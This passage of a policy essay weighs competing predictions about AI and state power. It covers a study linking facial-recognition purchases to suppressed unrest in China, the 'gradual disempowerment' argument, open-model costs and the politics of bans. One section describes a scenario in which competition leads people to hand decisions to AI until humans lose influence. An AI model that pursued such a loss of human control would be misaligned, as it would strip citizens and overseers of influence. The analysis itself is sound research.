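The best evidence comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of facial recognition in China that combined records of local unrest, police purchases and the software AI companies produced. According to ScienceBlog, the data covered 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts.

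The researchers first asked whether unrest led police to buy facial recognition. They found a large increase in purchases in the quarter after an episode of unrest and only a small one just before. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras, and forces that had acquired more facial recognition later hired fewer officers and moved towards skilled desk jobs.

It was harder to find out whether the technology worked. Police buy more of it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which can make protest more likely and which the police cannot influence. They found that the same weather produced less unrest in places whose police had already bought more of the technology, as it should if facial recognition suppresses unrest. AI bought by other government departments had no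 such effect, which makes it less likely that the difference arose because these places were richer or more modern.

The purchases also helped the companies. The study counted a police contract as politically motivated if the area had seen above-median unrest in the previous quarter. Two years after its first such contract, a company had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 percent, and some of these were for commercial customers. The company was also three times as likely to begin exporting. Companies without contracts did not appear to suffer. The same spending therefore gave the state control over protest and a stronger AI industry.

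Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI, or that its AI industry rests mainly on repression. Their data also predate today's language models. Facial recognition is most useful to someone with thousands of cameras and a database of faces, usually a government. A general-purpose model is useful to both the police and the people they watch, so the result may not carry over to open-weight models.

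Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue more generally that governments serve their citizens partly because citizens vote and partly because states need them to work, pay taxes and staff government offices. A government that neglects its people therefore weakens itself. Wages make up about 60 percent of the American economy. If AI did most of that work, a state could fund itself by taxing AI profits and would have little reason to keep its citizens represented. It could also use AI to influence what they believe, which would make it harder for them to organise against the change.

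This warning is about citizens losing power, and it does not imply that the people running the state would keep theirs. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push both officials and companies to hand decisions to AI, until humans in general have lost influence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI keeps advancing without interruption while human influence declines. That assumption is open to doubt, because AI depends on chip factories, power grids and investors, which may not last if the institutions around them decay.

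A more immediate reply is that a state may gain abilities from AI and still depend on a supplier for them. Woodward and Rogoyski note that when Anthropic shut off its two models in June, government users in allied countries had no remedy under their contracts. Other countries can run and supervise models on their own soil, but few can afford to train competitive ones, because the cost of training the most advanced models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. Even the United States could come to depend on a supplier whose models were far ahead of the rest.

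Of the earlier cases, Russia's messenger Max best supports this prediction. The Salt Typhoon intrusion counts most against it, because wiretap systems that had strengthened one state ended up helping a rival. The systems ran on machines that the first state did not secure.

### What each prediction expects by 2030

Aschenbrenner and Lambert gave dates. For the others, the table extends their arguments to 2030.

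| Prediction | What should be true by 2030 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying wins | Anyone with the hardware can run open models close to the best closed ones, whatever the law | Open models stop improving after governments restrict publication |
| States tolerate only what is harmless | The American government directs the most advanced work and bans powerful open models | Private companies still decide how to build and sell far stronger models |
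| Control moves to intermediaries | Private copies survive, but most use passes through hosts that follow government rules | Most businesses run models on their own machines or through foreign hosts |
| AI strengthens states | Governments monitor people more effectively and need fewer of them as staff | Governments lose more power to users and suppliers than they gain |

The last prediction will be the hardest to check because nobody has a good measure of a state's total power. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a slow process, so 2030 may be too early to judge it.

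### The facts that divide them

The cost of running capable models will affect whether intermediaries still matter. The processors needed to run one copy of Kimi K3 cost roughly $720,000 in 2026. The table shows what equally capable hardware and software would cost in 2030 at three rates of price decline.

| Each year, the cost falls | Cost in 2030 |
|---|---|
| By 30 percent | $173,000 |
| By half | $45,000 |
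| To a fifth | $1,150 |

Hardware prices have been falling by roughly 30 percent a year, according to figures that Gomes cites. Better software reduces the cost further by letting a smaller model do the same work. Gomes also cites Epoch AI's finding that prices charged for a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Those prices are for hosted services, which share processors among many customers, so they probably exaggerate how quickly a private copy gets cheaper. Most people would still need a host if a private copy cost $173,000, but if it cost $1,150, a government would have to search homes to find the copies.

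A catastrophe could change policy faster than any fall in price. Aschenbrenner expects "terrifying demonstrations" of AI to bring the government in, but the record of encryption is less clear. The San Bernardino killings led to a court order against Apple but no new law. The response would also depend heavily on whether investigators could trace an attack to a particular model, which is harder when the attackers run open weights on their own machines. The most prominent incidents so far have involved closed models, including OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. If that continues, the pressure for new rules may fall on the companies that make closed models rather than on open weights.

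The predictions also depend on whether the United States and China restrain themselves together. Lambert thinks that only a global agreement could limit how capable open models become, and that the world isn't close to one. If the United States banned a model that China allowed, criminals could still download it while law-abiding American companies went without. Acting alone may also strengthen the rival. Truth on the Market describes a study of the 2007 American export controls on China. The controls cut imports of the listed goods at first, but led the affected Chinese firms to do more research and file more patents on the same technologies. A joint limit on publishing the strongest models would weaken the prediction that copying wins much more than a limit imposed by one country, since every leading open developer needs a government willing to let it publish.

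Both sides of the argument over open weights include companies that stand to profit. According to Lawfare, a source close to the Trump administration told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months. Anthropic denies ever seeking one. On 22 July White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. Dean Ball of OpenAI, which competes with Moonshot, doubted that distillation could explain the model's performance.

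Lambert worried that open models had no rich company to defend them, but within two weeks Nvidia's chief executive was promoting the industry's letter in their favour. According to Foundation Capital's *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, the letter began with 25 companies and grew to more than 200. Foundation Capital is an investor, and many start-ups would save money if open models stayed legal. OpenAI and Google signed even though they earn far more from closed models, and Anthropic was the only major AI company that had not. American software companies also united against export controls on encryption in the 1990s, but they were defending their own products, whereas the best open models now come from their Chinese competitors.
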